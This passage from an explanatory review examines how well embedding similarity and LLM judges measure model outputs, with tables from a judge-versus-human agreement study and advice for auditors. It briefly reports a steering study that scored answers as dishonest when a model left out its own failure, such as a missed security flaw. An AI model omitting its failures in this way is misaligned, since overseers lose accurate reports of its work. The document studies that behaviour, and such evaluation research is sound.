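The last row is roughly what to expect within a single band, since each band covers a fifth of the ranking. The formula is exact only for linear relations, and real answers to one prompt might have more or less scatter. Even so, a correlation can fall from 0.86 to 0.32 without the encoder becoming less accurate. Some of the drop in Chen and colleagues' novelty figures, from 0.79 to 0.38, probably has the same cause. A low correlation within a prompt is still a practical problem, because the errors are then large compared with the differences an auditor wants to detect. An auditor should therefore calculate the correlation on answers to the same prompt, even if a mixed sample would give a higher figure.

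### Using embeddings to check a judge

Researchers also use embedding similarity to check a judge's results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares the judge's scores with embedding similarity and a third measure, based on the probability that the unsteered model, under a well-behaved system prompt, assigned to each steered answer. Steering worked best at the same layers on all three measures. The paper calls this convergent validation and presents it as evidence that the improvement isn't an artefact of the evaluation.

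Comparing the judge's scores with embedding similarity can rule out explanations that depend on the judge alone, such as a quirk of its scoring prompt or a bias toward certain phrases. It is less informative about honesty. In the study's tests, an answer counted as dishonest if it left out a specific failure by the model, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. An answer could omit this admission and still be very similar to the baseline if it discussed the same review in the same tone. The embeddings support the claim that steering made the answers broadly normal again, but the evidence that they were honest comes mainly from the judge.

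*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* is an even easier case. It trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model name the hidden topic of its training, and a judge scores the named topic's similarity to the correct one from 1 to 5. For one Qwen model, the add-on averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 questions. With gaps this large, almost any reasonable similarity measure would rank the methods in the same order as the judge, and cosine similarity did. That agreement reveals little about the judge's accuracy on close cases, such as its score of 4 for "Artistic Expression" when the correct topic was "Art Exhibitions".

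### What agreement with a judge proves

These comparisons are only as reliable as the judges' scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges, 15 of them base models and the rest fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions. The most useful results come from five of the base models, which scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had independently rated every answer. The table shows the average correlation for each kind of pair.

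| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person agreement as a share of agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues class two of their three rubrics as subjective. The third, task quality, covers requirements that a rater can verify. On the subjective rubrics, two LLM judges agreed with each other as much as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less. An evaluator who had only the judges' scores would see the judges agree and might wrongly conclude that they could replace people.

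Averaging can also hide this problem. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with the mean of the three human ratings, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. It rose because an average of several ratings is easier to match than one person's. For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the mean of the other two.

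They then averaged the scores of several judges. The first four rows below give correlations calculated from the angles they published. The last row gives the highest correlation possible with the average of two people's ratings, using the earlier formula with $k=2$.

| Correlation with the mean of two people | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
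| Five judges, averaged | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited judges, extrapolated | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| One other person | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited people, calculated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match one person on the subjective rubrics. That conclusion is fragile for hallucinations, where the margin is only about 0.01 and depends on extrapolating from five judges. But one person is a noisy standard, so the last row is a better guide. An unlimited panel of judges would still be far below an unlimited panel of people, because averaging doesn't remove the errors the judges share.

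Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. On a second set of answers, about health, the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement may not be the same size in other settings. It ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu, and the judges scored single answers rather than differences between two answers.

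If judges from different companies can make the same errors, a judge and an encoder might too. Developers train both on large collections of text that probably overlap, and some encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding, are adapted language models. Length and style affect embeddings, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour long and fluent text. Judges and encoders can't share all their errors, since a judge matched teachers' choices about lesson notes much better than any encoder did. Still, the possibility of shared errors weakens the evidence from agreement between a judge and an encoder, or between two judges, such as the pair that rejected the false positives in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit.

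An auditor could use human ratings of a sample to estimate how much the judge and the encoder have in common beyond what people recognise. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with people's average rating at 0.6 and the encoder's at 0.5. If the judge and the encoder had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate with each other at $0.6\times0.5=0.30$. A correlation of 0.79 would mean that most of their agreement comes from something the human ratings don't reflect, such as length. The auditor has to average ratings from several people, because noise in the ratings lowers both correlations with them and makes the excess look larger than it is.

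People should review some pairs of answers that the judge and the encoder both rate as similar, as well as pairs on which they conflict. A sample of only the conflicts would contain none of the errors that the two measures share. For example, both could rate two answers as similar even though one omits a warning or reaches a different verdict.
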